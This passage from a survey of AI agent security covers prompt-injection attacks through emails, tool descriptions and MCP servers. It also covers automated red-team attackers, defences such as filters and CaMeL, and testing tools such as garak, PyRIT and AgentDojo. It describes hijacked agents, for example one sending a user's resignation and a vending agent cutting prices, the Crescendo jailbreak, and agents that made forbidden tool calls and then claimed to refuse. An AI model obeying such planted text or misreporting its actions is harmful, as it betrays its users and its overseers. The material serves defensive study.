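A tool can also be dangerous because its code accepts the model's input without validating it. For example, the description of the tool for saving attachments may state that it writes only inside one folder, but the code may never check the file path it receives. If a malicious email influences the path the model supplies, the tool may overwrite a file outside that folder.

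In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) argue that tools should treat everything a model sends them as untrusted. They tested six orchestration layers, the part of a harness that turns a model's output into tool calls. In all six, an attacker could control both which tool was called and what inputs it received.

ToFu tests tools by fuzzing, automatically feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, so they can miss a tool that reads a forbidden file and then finishes normally. ToFu uses the tool's description to work out what each input should mean, then checks whether the tool behaves accordingly. It uses a language model to help choose the checks and starting inputs, but not to judge the results.

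The team tested 273 public MCP servers, usually for 60 seconds per tool. After reviewing the results by hand and removing duplicates, it confirmed 253 bugs in 118 servers. Of these, 64 let a tool reach files outside its permitted area, and three let an attacker run operating-system commands. In another 173, tools copied hostile text into their output or logs without making it safe. These bugs are often less serious.

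These servers are not a random sample of MCP servers. The team excluded projects with fewer than ten stars on GitHub. Many others would not run without accounts or outside services, which probably removed many tools for email and business data. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it did not own, so testers need a sandbox even for tools that are not malicious.

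A combination of tools on one server can also create a flaw. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that blocks dangerous commands and another that writes files. Used together, the tools could get around the block. Ordinary code analysis can miss this because neither tool calls the other, and they are connected only when a model or user runs them in sequence.

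Zha and colleagues used language models and conventional code analysis to examine 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Their system reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 involved several tools. To see how many were real, they tried to reproduce all 150 flaws reported in a sample of 100 servers. They confirmed 105 of the 130 that involved a single tool and 19 of the 20 that involved a combination. When they ran only the last tool in each confirmed combination, none of the 19 attacks worked, which supports testing tools together.

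The sample's confirmation rate cannot be applied to all 27,123 reports, because servers with at least 50 tools produced 30.9 per cent of all reports about combinations but none of the ones in the sample. The system also misses flaws. A version with fewer filters led to 44 confirmed findings that the full version had missed, though it produced many more false alarms.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

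The headline percentages measure different things:

| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Vulnerable combinations of model, configuration and scenario | 22.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | Runs in which data reached the attacker | 0–100%, depending on model and condition |
| Ananto and colleagues | Tested servers with at least one verified bug | 43% |
| Zha and colleagues | Sampled reports that the team could reproduce | 83% |

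The 83 per cent measures how reliable the reports are, not how many tools are unsafe, so stricter filtering could raise it without any tool becoming more dangerous. A server with one minor bug counts the same towards the 43 per cent as a server with several serious ones. Leaving out the weakest models would lower the 22.9 per cent.

According to Shaikh and Montaruli, *MCPTox* tested 20 agents on 45 real servers and found that attacks using poisoned tool descriptions had success rates of up to 72.8 per cent. Because that figure is a maximum, it is closer to the highest rate for any model in Shaikh and Montaruli's own tests, 49.7 per cent, than to their average in what it measures. The comparison still needs care because *MCPTox* counted calls that a model intended to make, whether or not they ran.

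Shaikh and Montaruli assume an attacker who controls a server, while Lee and colleagues assume one who controls a script on a web page. Ananto and colleagues sent harmful inputs straight to the tools, without testing whether a model would produce them. For the email assistant, a tester would have to check both whether a stranger's email can make the model send a harmful file path to the attachment tool and whether the tool accepts it.

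## How do automated attackers search for failures, and do defences hold?

Hostile text can reach the email assistant through emails, attachments, tool descriptions and tool results, and an attacker can word it in endless ways. Human testers can try only a small share of the possibilities, so red teams increasingly use software, often another language model, to write and run the attacks.

### The basic loop

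Most automated attackers repeat four steps:

1. Propose. The attacker writes text for a place it controls, such as the body of an email.
2. Run. A test copy of the agent receives an ordinary task that leads it to read the text.
3. Score. A judge decides whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, or how close it came.
4. Revise. The attacker uses the score to decide what to try next.

The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. For the deadline attack, the judge could be a short program that checks whether the notice is still unread. If the judge read only the assistant's reply, the search could start to favour attacks that are scored as successes but don't change the mailbox.

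The main methods differ in how they propose and revise attacks, and in what they need from the target:

| Method | How it finds attacks | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Puts the attacker's aim into wording that people wrote in advance | Only a place to put the text |
| Model-written attacks | A language model writes text for the situation and rewrites it after failures | At least the result of each attempt |
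| Search | Keeps many candidates and develops the most promising ones | Many runs on the same task, usually with a view of the agent's actions |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an attacker model by rewarding it for successful attacks | Many practice runs against the target or a similar model |

The groups overlap. *PISmith* (2026), which introduces an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, uses only three categories: static, search-based and reinforcement-learning attacks.

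Attackers also differ in how much they can see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model-written attacker that receives only the success rate of each attack. An outsider could often get the same information, for example by checking whether payments had arrived. A laboratory that attacks its own product can show the attacker far more, including the agent's private reasoning. Gradient-based attacks, which need access to a model's internals, do not transfer directly to agents because tool calls interrupt the gradient calculation.

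*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that searching for an attack can take hundreds of runs for a single task. That makes search a good stress test but impractical for producing thousands of attacks to train a defence. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation to prepare, but can then write attacks for new tasks with little computation.

### Credit for partial progress

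When almost every attack fails, a success-or-failure score gives the attacker little to learn from. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) addresses this with TrajRed, an attacker that gets credit for partial progress. The red team lists the tool calls an attack would require, and the score is the share of them the agent makes in order. If an attack needs the email assistant to find an invoice and then forward it, an email scores one half when the assistant only finds the invoice.

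Zhu and Yang tested TrajRed on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks, with the small open model Qwen3-4B as the target. TrajRed's success rate averaged 41.8 per cent across four kinds of work, compared with 34.9 per cent for the next best automated method and 21.3 per cent for the best fixed template. Results for the templates were also inconsistent. One template succeeded in half of the cases set in Slack, a workplace chat service, but in none of the banking cases.

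These averages give each kind of work equal weight, although 82 cases involved general office work and only 16 involved Slack, where TrajRed did best. Counting all 141 cases equally would reduce TrajRed's rate to about 29 per cent and its best rival's to about 25 per cent. The method also requires an attacker who knows which tool calls the attack needs and can see which ones the agent made. A company's own red team usually has that information, but an outsider attacking by email does not.

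A low attack success rate can simply mean that the agent is incompetent. TrajRed almost never succeeded against the smallest model that Zhu and Yang tested, which also completed few ordinary tasks. Evaluations of attacks should therefore also measure usefulness, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

### DecodingTrust-Agent

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test bed, with more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, including finance, law, medicine and customer service. The environments imitate products such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and agents reach them through copies of the real products' MCP tools. Testers can inspect and reset every simulated account.

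The platform's autonomous attacker starts with a harmful goal and a program that checks whether the agent has achieved it. It draws on a library of known techniques and a memory of earlier attempts, then chooses where to place hostile text. The options are the user's prompt, a tool description, content in the environment and a "skill" (reusable instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of job), and the attacker can combine them. When an attack fails, a second judge reads the record and suggests why, for example that the agent never saw the text.

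Chen and colleagues developed their attacks against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents. They selected successful ones by hand and replayed them unchanged against eight other combinations of model and harness:

| Agent | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Attacks by the user that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
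| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |

When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the same harmful goals openly, almost all refused. The attacks therefore depended on disguising the goal or spreading it over several steps. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent against both kinds of attack, but in their own figures OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted indirect attacks better.

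The ranking is tentative because the attacker never adapted to any of these eight agents. An attacker who revised the attacks for Claude Code, for instance, would probably succeed more than 25.2 per cent of the time. Agents that closely resemble the original target may also look less secure than they would against attacks developed on a different agent. GPT-5.2 had lower attack success rates in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's kit. Chen and colleagues credit better harness design, but part of the difference could arise because they developed the attacks on OpenAI's kit.

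Attack success rates depended heavily on where the hostile text appeared. Against Gemini 3 Pro, 63.4 per cent of attacks through tools succeeded, compared with 26.7 per cent of attacks through content such as emails.

Automation still required people. Seventeen specialists spent about 16,000 hours over 20 months building and checking the platform and its tests, and access to models cost the team about $120,000.

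### What OpenAI reports about its own attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would respond, including the agent's reasoning. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

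In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds a hostile email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and used records of them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The post gives no success rates. OpenAI expects prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

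OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker, which the company trained alongside a group of defending models. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to earn its reward. OpenAI then tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers. Software can make many more attempts than people, which may explain part of the gap.

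GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used its attacks on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order another expensive item and sell it for 50 cents, and cancelled a customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, with no loss of general ability. But almost a fifth of the attacks in the Trajectory Labs tests succeeded against the same model in Codex with full access. The two tests used different attacks and set-ups, and a model can resist nearly all attacks from the attacker that helped train it while remaining vulnerable to someone else's.

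### Does a better attacker produce a better defence?

Training a model on successful attacks would seem to work best with an attacker that succeeds often. He, Wang and colleagues tested this idea with two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer to test defences that had held up well against fixed attacks. PISmith, which came later, is designed to learn better when successes are rare.

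PISmith and RL-Hammer worked on the same 560 practice tasks from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

He, Wang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three attacks that neither copy had been trained on, one fixed and two search-based. For each copy, the table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The table also includes a second model, a second training method and the team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

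| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating correct behaviour | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitating correct behaviour | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The other three gaps are only one or two tasks each, and one of them favours PISmith. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results therefore come from known weak spots and probably overstate how often a typical task fails.

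The study still gives good reason to doubt that a higher success rate in practice guarantees a better defence. He, Wang and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, it can keep earning its reward by reusing that technique on other tasks. Both attackers include measures to encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording, so the attacker can earn that reward by rephrasing the same idea. The defender then trains on thousands of versions of a few techniques and remains vulnerable to others.

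To check this explanation, the team used a language model to describe the technique behind each successful attack. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques found so far accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection of techniques levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early in training. Nobody has checked the model's scores against human judgement, and the collections differed in size, so repetition may be only part of the cause.

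PIPETTE-Red gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique not yet in the collection. Its score on the same scale rose to about 0.60. It also collected more successful attacks than either rival (8,299 on Qwen3-4B) and produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, and the variety of techniques may matter more than the number of attacks.

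A vendor that advertises thousands of successful red-team attacks should be able to say how many techniques they represent. For the email assistant, 500 rewordings of one hostile email would be much less informative than 20 attacks that work in different ways.

### Three kinds of defence

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) sorts defences by where they act. Developers can train the model to resist hostile instructions, filter or mark the text before the model reads it, or set limits outside the model that hold regardless of what it reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

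#### Training the model

He, Wang and colleagues compared several trained models under a search that rewrote its attack up to 248 times per task. The figures below compare each trained model with the version that lacked the extra training:

| Model and added training | Tasks hijacked out of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 7 before, 5 after | 40.2% before, 29.9% after |
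| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 7 before, 1 after | 40.2% before, 41.2% after |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 28 before, 12 after | 93.8% before, 84.5% after |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 28 before, 2 after | 93.8% before, 92.8% after |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 37 before, 4 after | 50.5% before, 49.5% after |

Tests with fixed attacks can mislead. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average against the Llama model trained with Meta SecAlign, but the automated search still hijacked five tasks, only two fewer than before the training. The training also made the model noticeably less useful.

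An agent can resist attacks very well by stopping work whenever it sees something suspicious, so training it to resist attacks can make it less useful. PIPETTE is designed to avoid this by training the agent to check, before it acts, whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The email assistant could then ignore a hostile sentence in an email and still use the rest of the message.

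PIPETTE's results are the best in this comparison, but its designers ran the tests. They searched with a small attacker model that had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, and they did not train a new attacker against the hardened models. A stronger or more specialised attacker might find more failures.

Willison (2026) thinks that laboratories' own training is making injections much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. He points out that 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach.

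#### Filtering what the model reads

A filter checks emails, web pages and tool results, and removes anything that looks like an injection. Some discard the whole item, while others try to cut out only the hostile part.

Ma and colleagues tested four filters with their model-written attacker. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0 per cent of cases. For DataFilter, the rate rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent, and for ProtectAI from 7.2 to 15.4 per cent. The attacker had no information about which filter was in use, only the success rate of its attacks. The agent's model also affected the result. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard rose to only 4.6 per cent.

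Attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request was vague. Against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the user had specified the action and its details, but in 54.2 per cent when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. Hostile text in such a document can look like an ordinary item on a to-do list, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little to detect. A user who asks the email assistant to deal with the whole inbox gives an attacker the same opportunity.

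Filters can also remove text that the agent needs. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the number of completed ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. Li and colleagues found even larger losses on AgentDyn, where agents must follow some instructions from outside, such as a login instruction on a checkout page. With GPT-4o, usefulness fell from 53.3 per cent to 10.0 per cent with PIGuard and to zero with ProtectAI.

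On AgentDojo, however, He, Wang and colleagues found that a Qwen3-4B agent with PIGuard completed slightly more ordinary tasks than one without it. When the data contained attacks, the agent with PIGuard did worse than the unprotected one, because the filter removed useful information along with the hostile text. A filter's effect on an agent's usefulness seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the agent, so a company needs to measure it on its own product.

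Zhu and Yang's defence, TrajGuard, extends filtering to the agent's actions. A second model checks incoming text and proposed tool calls, using records of earlier TrajRed attacks as examples. TrajGuard reduced TrajRed's success from 41.8 per cent to zero, while usefulness fell only from 54.0 to 52.7 per cent. An ordinary detector reduced usefulness to 27.8 per cent and still let 6.4 per cent of the attacks through. The result is promising, but Zhu and Yang did not let TrajRed adapt to the defence, and an attacker that could revise its text after each block might do better.

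#### Separating untrusted content from control

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not try to recognise hostile text. It limits what any outside text can influence. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it divides the work:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside content. It writes a plan as a short program that sets out which tools to call and how data should move between them.
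2. A separate "quarantined" model reads the emails or web pages and extracts the information that the plan needs. It can't call tools or give instructions to the planning model.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each piece of information with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security rules and blocks calls that break them.

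Separating the two models prevents a stranger's email from adding a step to the plan. The labels address a subtler attack, which changes a value in a correct plan. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send a document to an address mentioned in an email, a hostile message may supply a false address. The label shows that the address came from outside, so the interpreter can refuse to send the document there. This resembles Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, since each action carries a record of the authority behind it.

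In the deadline attack, the plan for a summary would not include a call to mark messages as read, so the hostile email could not trigger one. The email might still cause the quarantined model to omit the notice, because the plan does not control the summary's content.

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, even against the adaptive attacker. They explain that rewording an injection should not help against CaMeL if its security rules are correct. The remaining weak points are the rules and the values that untrusted text can change. A test aimed at those would be more informative about CaMeL than one that mainly searches for better wording.

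Few other studies have tested adaptive attacks against this kind of defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which uses rules to restrict tool calls. A fixed attack succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time and an adaptive one 2.6 per cent, but the test was small. The study leaves CaMeL for future work.

Estimates of how much the CaMeL defence reduces usefulness vary widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. He, Wang and colleagues measured a fall in usefulness from 61.9 to 57.7 per cent with Qwen3-4B, and a slight rise with Llama-3.1-8B. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of their five models. On AgentDyn, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any tasks with CaMeL.

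The kind of task explains much of this variation. Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. Every AgentDyn task requires this. CaMeL commits to a plan at the start, and it completed none of them. Its attack success rate on AgentDyn was also zero, but an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to hijack. Meta SecAlign had the best balance of security and task completion on AgentDyn, completing 55 per cent of the tasks while fixed attacks succeeded 9 per cent of the time.

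The email assistant could use a fixed plan when the user asks for a summary of urgent mail, because the steps are the same every time. A request to sort out a delivery problem is harder to handle this way, since the next step may depend on what the courier wrote. For such jobs the company would have to rely more on the model's training, and could ask the user to confirm any message or payment not specified in the original request.

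## What do the open-source testing tools do, and what do they miss?

The company behind the email assistant doesn't have to write an automated attacker from scratch. Several free, open-source tools supply attacks, run them and score the results. They differ mainly in what they run:

- garak is a scanner that sends a large collection of ready-made probes.
- PyRIT is a kit for building longer attacks, including conversations of many turns.
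- Promptfoo generates a suite of tests for a particular application.
- AgentDojo and Inspect run agents in simulated or isolated environments.
- A.I.G checks MCP servers and other components that an agent depends on.

Most of the details in the table come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compared 16 products on 9 November 2026. The version numbers for garak and PyRIT are newer and come from the tools' package pages.

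| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 (October 2026) |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs | MIT | 0.1.35 (October 2025) |
| Inspect | UK AISI | MIT | 0.3.288 (November 2026) |
| A.I.G | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9 (November 2026) |

### garak

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares garak to nmap, which scans computer networks for weak points. A "generator" connects garak to the target, which can be a bare model or a finished application. A probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a detector checks each answer for that failure. Optional "buffs" translate, paraphrase or encode the prompts before garak sends them. garak has more than 190 probes, which test for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, invented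 facts and other weaknesses. Some probes send fixed prompts, while others adapt to the target's answers.

To scan the email assistant, a tester would connect garak to the test copy and choose some prompt-injection probes. garak sends each prompt five times by default, and the detector marks every answer. The results show how many answers were acceptable out of the total, so 840/840 means that none of the 840 answers failed. At five answers per prompt, those would come from 168 prompts. garak also saves a full record of the run and a separate log of the successful attacks.

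In one of NVIDIA's examples, ChatGPT failed many more tests with encoded prompts than an older model did. The older model probably couldn't decode most of the prompts, so its better score doesn't mean it was more secure.

For agents, garak has a probe called Agent Breaker, which is off by default. According to garak's reference page, the tester lists the agent's purpose and tools or lets the probe query the agent for them. An attacking model then analyzes each tool and makes up to five attempts to misuse it. Each attempt starts a new conversation, but the attacking model uses earlier failures to improve the next attempt.

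A language model judges whether each attempt worked. According to garak's documentation, this judge reads the agent's replies and counts partial successes as well as complete ones if its confidence is high enough.

This could produce both false positives and false negatives with the email assistant. If the assistant claimed to have sent a message that the harness had blocked, the judge might record a successful attack. If the assistant marked the deadline notice as read but returned a normal-looking summary, the judge would have no sign that anything had happened. Agent Breaker also attacks through the conversation, so it imitates a malicious user rather than a stranger who plants an email. When it relies on the agent to list its own tools, it will not test any that the agent leaves out.

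### PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for people who want to attack a system by hand, and a programming framework. The framework suits a team that knows which attack it wants to run, because the tester chooses and combines the parts:

- a target, which can be a model, a web page or a complete application
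- a set of objectives or prompts
- an attack strategy, which may send one prompt or hold a long conversation
- converters, which change the wording or format of a prompt
- a scorer, which judges the response
- a memory, which stores every conversation and score.

In a well-known strategy called Crescendo, an attacking model starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden request. A scanner that sends isolated prompts would miss a weakness that appears only after several turns.

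PyRIT can also test indirect prompt injection. In Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection Attack (XPIA) via a website*, PyRIT puts a hostile web page in online storage and has an agent summarise it. Microsoft notes that this also works with an email. To try the deadline attack, the tester would have PyRIT place the hostile email in the test mailbox and ask the assistant for a summary. PyRIT would then pass the summary to the scorer and save the result.

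If the application is hard to automate, a person can trigger it and paste its output into PyRIT, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.workflow*. PyRIT scores the output in either case. A scorer given the deadline could detect that the summary omits it, but wouldn't detect that the assistant had marked the notice as read. PyRIT accepts custom scorers, so a programmer could write one that checks the mailbox.

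Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* reports that PyRIT 1.0.0, released on 24 July 2026, added some techniques from garak, so a company that runs both tools doesn't get two fully independent checks. Microsoft (2025) also uses PyRIT in its hosted AI Red Teaming Agent, which it extended from testing models to testing agents in November 2025.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) compares PyRIT with the alliance's own guide to testing agents. The evaluators connected PyRIT to GPT-4 and found it strong at sending large numbers of prompts, holding hostile conversations, scoring answers and keeping records. They also found that using it takes expertise. For example, many models refuse to write attacks, so the tester has to find a suitable attacking model and check the quality of its output.

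One major criticism of PyRIT is that it tests how a model responds but doesn't run an agent, so it can't observe tool calls, track an agent's internal state or check whether a system enforces its permissions. In a PyRIT test of roles, for example, the tester might tell a model that it is now an administrator and see whether it responds as one, but the test doesn't change any account's permissions.

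| What a tester wants to check | PyRIT's support, according to the alliance |
|---|---|
| Hostile conversations over several turns | Full |
| Response to a false claim of authority | Available with custom prompts and scorers |
| Misuse of tools | Partial, because PyRIT reads only the text about tools |
| Behaviour over long tasks | Partial, with no built-in way to detect drift |
| The agent's internal state | None |
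| Several agents working together | None |

The evaluation includes a plan for measuring tool misuse with 20 prompts. Its sample results show 19 refusals, one unclear answer and no successful attacks, but Cloud Security Alliance presents these figures under a heading about expected output, so they may be illustrative. The plan counts refusals in text, so it would record a refusal even if a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message, as some did in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests.

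The evaluation is sometimes inconsistent about the gap it identifies. Some of its tables recommend PyRIT for verifying that a system enforces the boundaries between roles, although the text explains that PyRIT tests only simulate roles. The evaluation also predates PyRIT 1.0.0 and describes only limited built-in connections to applications. PyRIT can now drive a web application through a browser, which makes a real agent easier to reach. But Microsoft still describes PyRIT's scorers as evaluating responses, so the main criticism appears to hold.

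*Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up from the Cloud Security Alliance, recommends using PyRIT to send the attacks and separate software to record the agent's tool calls. The tester can then compare the model's responses with the agent's actions.

### RAMPART

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (May 2026) describes RAMPART as a framework built on PyRIT for the engineers who develop an agent. The engineers write each attack as an automated test, in the same format as their other software tests, and can rerun it whenever they change the product.

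Microsoft's *XPIA* sets out the procedure for indirect injection. For the deadline attack, it would go like this:

1. RAMPART puts the hostile email in the test mailbox and waits until the assistant can find it.
2. It sends an ordinary request for a summary of urgent mail.
3. An adapter, which the company's engineers write, passes back the assistant's reply and its tool calls.
4. An evaluator checks for a call that marks the deadline notice as read.
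5. RAMPART removes the email and reports the result.

Some adapters capture only the agent's replies. If a test with such an adapter finds nothing wrong and records no tool calls, RAMPART changes the result from "safe" to "undetermined", because the agent may have used tools that the adapter could not detect. PyRIT's usual scorers and garak's Agent Breaker give no such warning, so testers using them have to remember this uncertainty.

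RAMPART can repeat a test and pass it if enough of the runs are safe. One of Microsoft's examples uses five runs and requires 80 per cent of them to be safe, so the test passes even if one attack succeeds. A system that falls for an attack 30 per cent of the time would still pass this test about 53 per cent of the time, if the runs are independent. This may be tolerable for a minor fault, but a stranger can send the email assistant far more than five emails, which gives the attack more chances to work.

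### Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. According to the project's page, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains open source under the MIT licence. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool.

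OpenAI now maintains a tool that companies use to compare its models with competitors' models. Anyone can check the code for bias, which reduces the conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides which tests the standard version includes. NVIDIA and Microsoft have a similar conflict because they also sell AI products.

Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* describes the parts of its tool. The tester explains the application's purpose and limits in ordinary language. Plugins write test cases for particular weaknesses, such as access to another user's data. Strategies turn each test case into an attack, for example by spreading it over several messages. A grader compares the outcome with the stated purpose.

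The tester would specify that the email assistant may read and summarise mail but not change it. A plugin that tests for excessive agency, where an agent goes beyond its intended role, would generate requests designed to cause this. Promptfoo would send the requests to the test copy, grade the results and list the failures in a report the tester can open in a browser.

By default, the grader might receive only the assistant's replies. Promptfoo can also collect traces, which are timed records of an agent's model calls, tool calls and safety checks. With traces, the grader can distinguish an agent that refused from one that made the forbidden call and then refused. After fixing a fault, developers can keep a test that fails if the same tool call appears again.

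Traces also help testers locate a fault. Promptfoo gives the example of an agent with a content filter followed by a check on the user's privileges. Blocked attacks looked the same from outside whichever control stopped them, but the traces showed which one had. When tracing is on, Promptfoo also shares a summary of the traces with the attacking model unless the tester turns this off. An outsider wouldn't have that summary, so the test may overstate what one could achieve.

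Tracing works only if the company's developers make the agent record its steps, and a badly chosen filter can hide the relevant ones. A trace also might not show what happened inside the mail service after the agent called it. The grader is usually another language model, which can misjudge the evidence. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the guide to another testing kit, warns that a pass from such a judge is not a guarantee.

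### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with its own tasks, data and tools. It simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a bank; and a travel service. It includes 97 ordinary tasks for the agent and 27 goals for the attacker. In the bank, for example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send money to a different account.

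AgentDojo pairs every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting:

| Setting | Ordinary tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each test case, AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where the agent should come across it during the task, such as in the body of an email. The agent then does the task with simulated tools. Afterwards, one short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Both programs rely mainly on the final state of the simulated accounts, so they don't need a language model to judge the result.

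This produces three scores: the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo* (2024) argues for measuring usefulness and security together, because an agent that does no work is easy to keep secure.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed texts, and developers have had plenty of time to train models and filters against them. Ma and colleagues' tests of filters showed that an agent can resist a fixed attack and still fail against an adaptive one. A company that reports a low attack success rate on AgentDojo should therefore state which attacks it used.

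The benchmark remains useful because its attacks are separate from the rest of it. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it so that researchers could add new tasks, defences and attacks. Ma and colleagues, like Zhu and Yang, kept the simulated accounts and used their own attackers. The shared tasks also make it easier to compare a new defence with earlier ones.

The US AI Safety Institute also extended AgentDojo, creating *AgentDojo-Inspect* to study how attackers hijack agents. According to UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, this work was part of a joint red-teaming exercise by the US and UK institutes.

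AgentDojo has other limits that better attacks don't fix. Few of its tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so it barely tests open-ended work. It also runs the model with AgentDojo's own harness and tools, so it won't detect flaws in the email assistant's real harness, such as wrongly labeling a stranger's text as a message from the user.

### Inspect and the Arena kit

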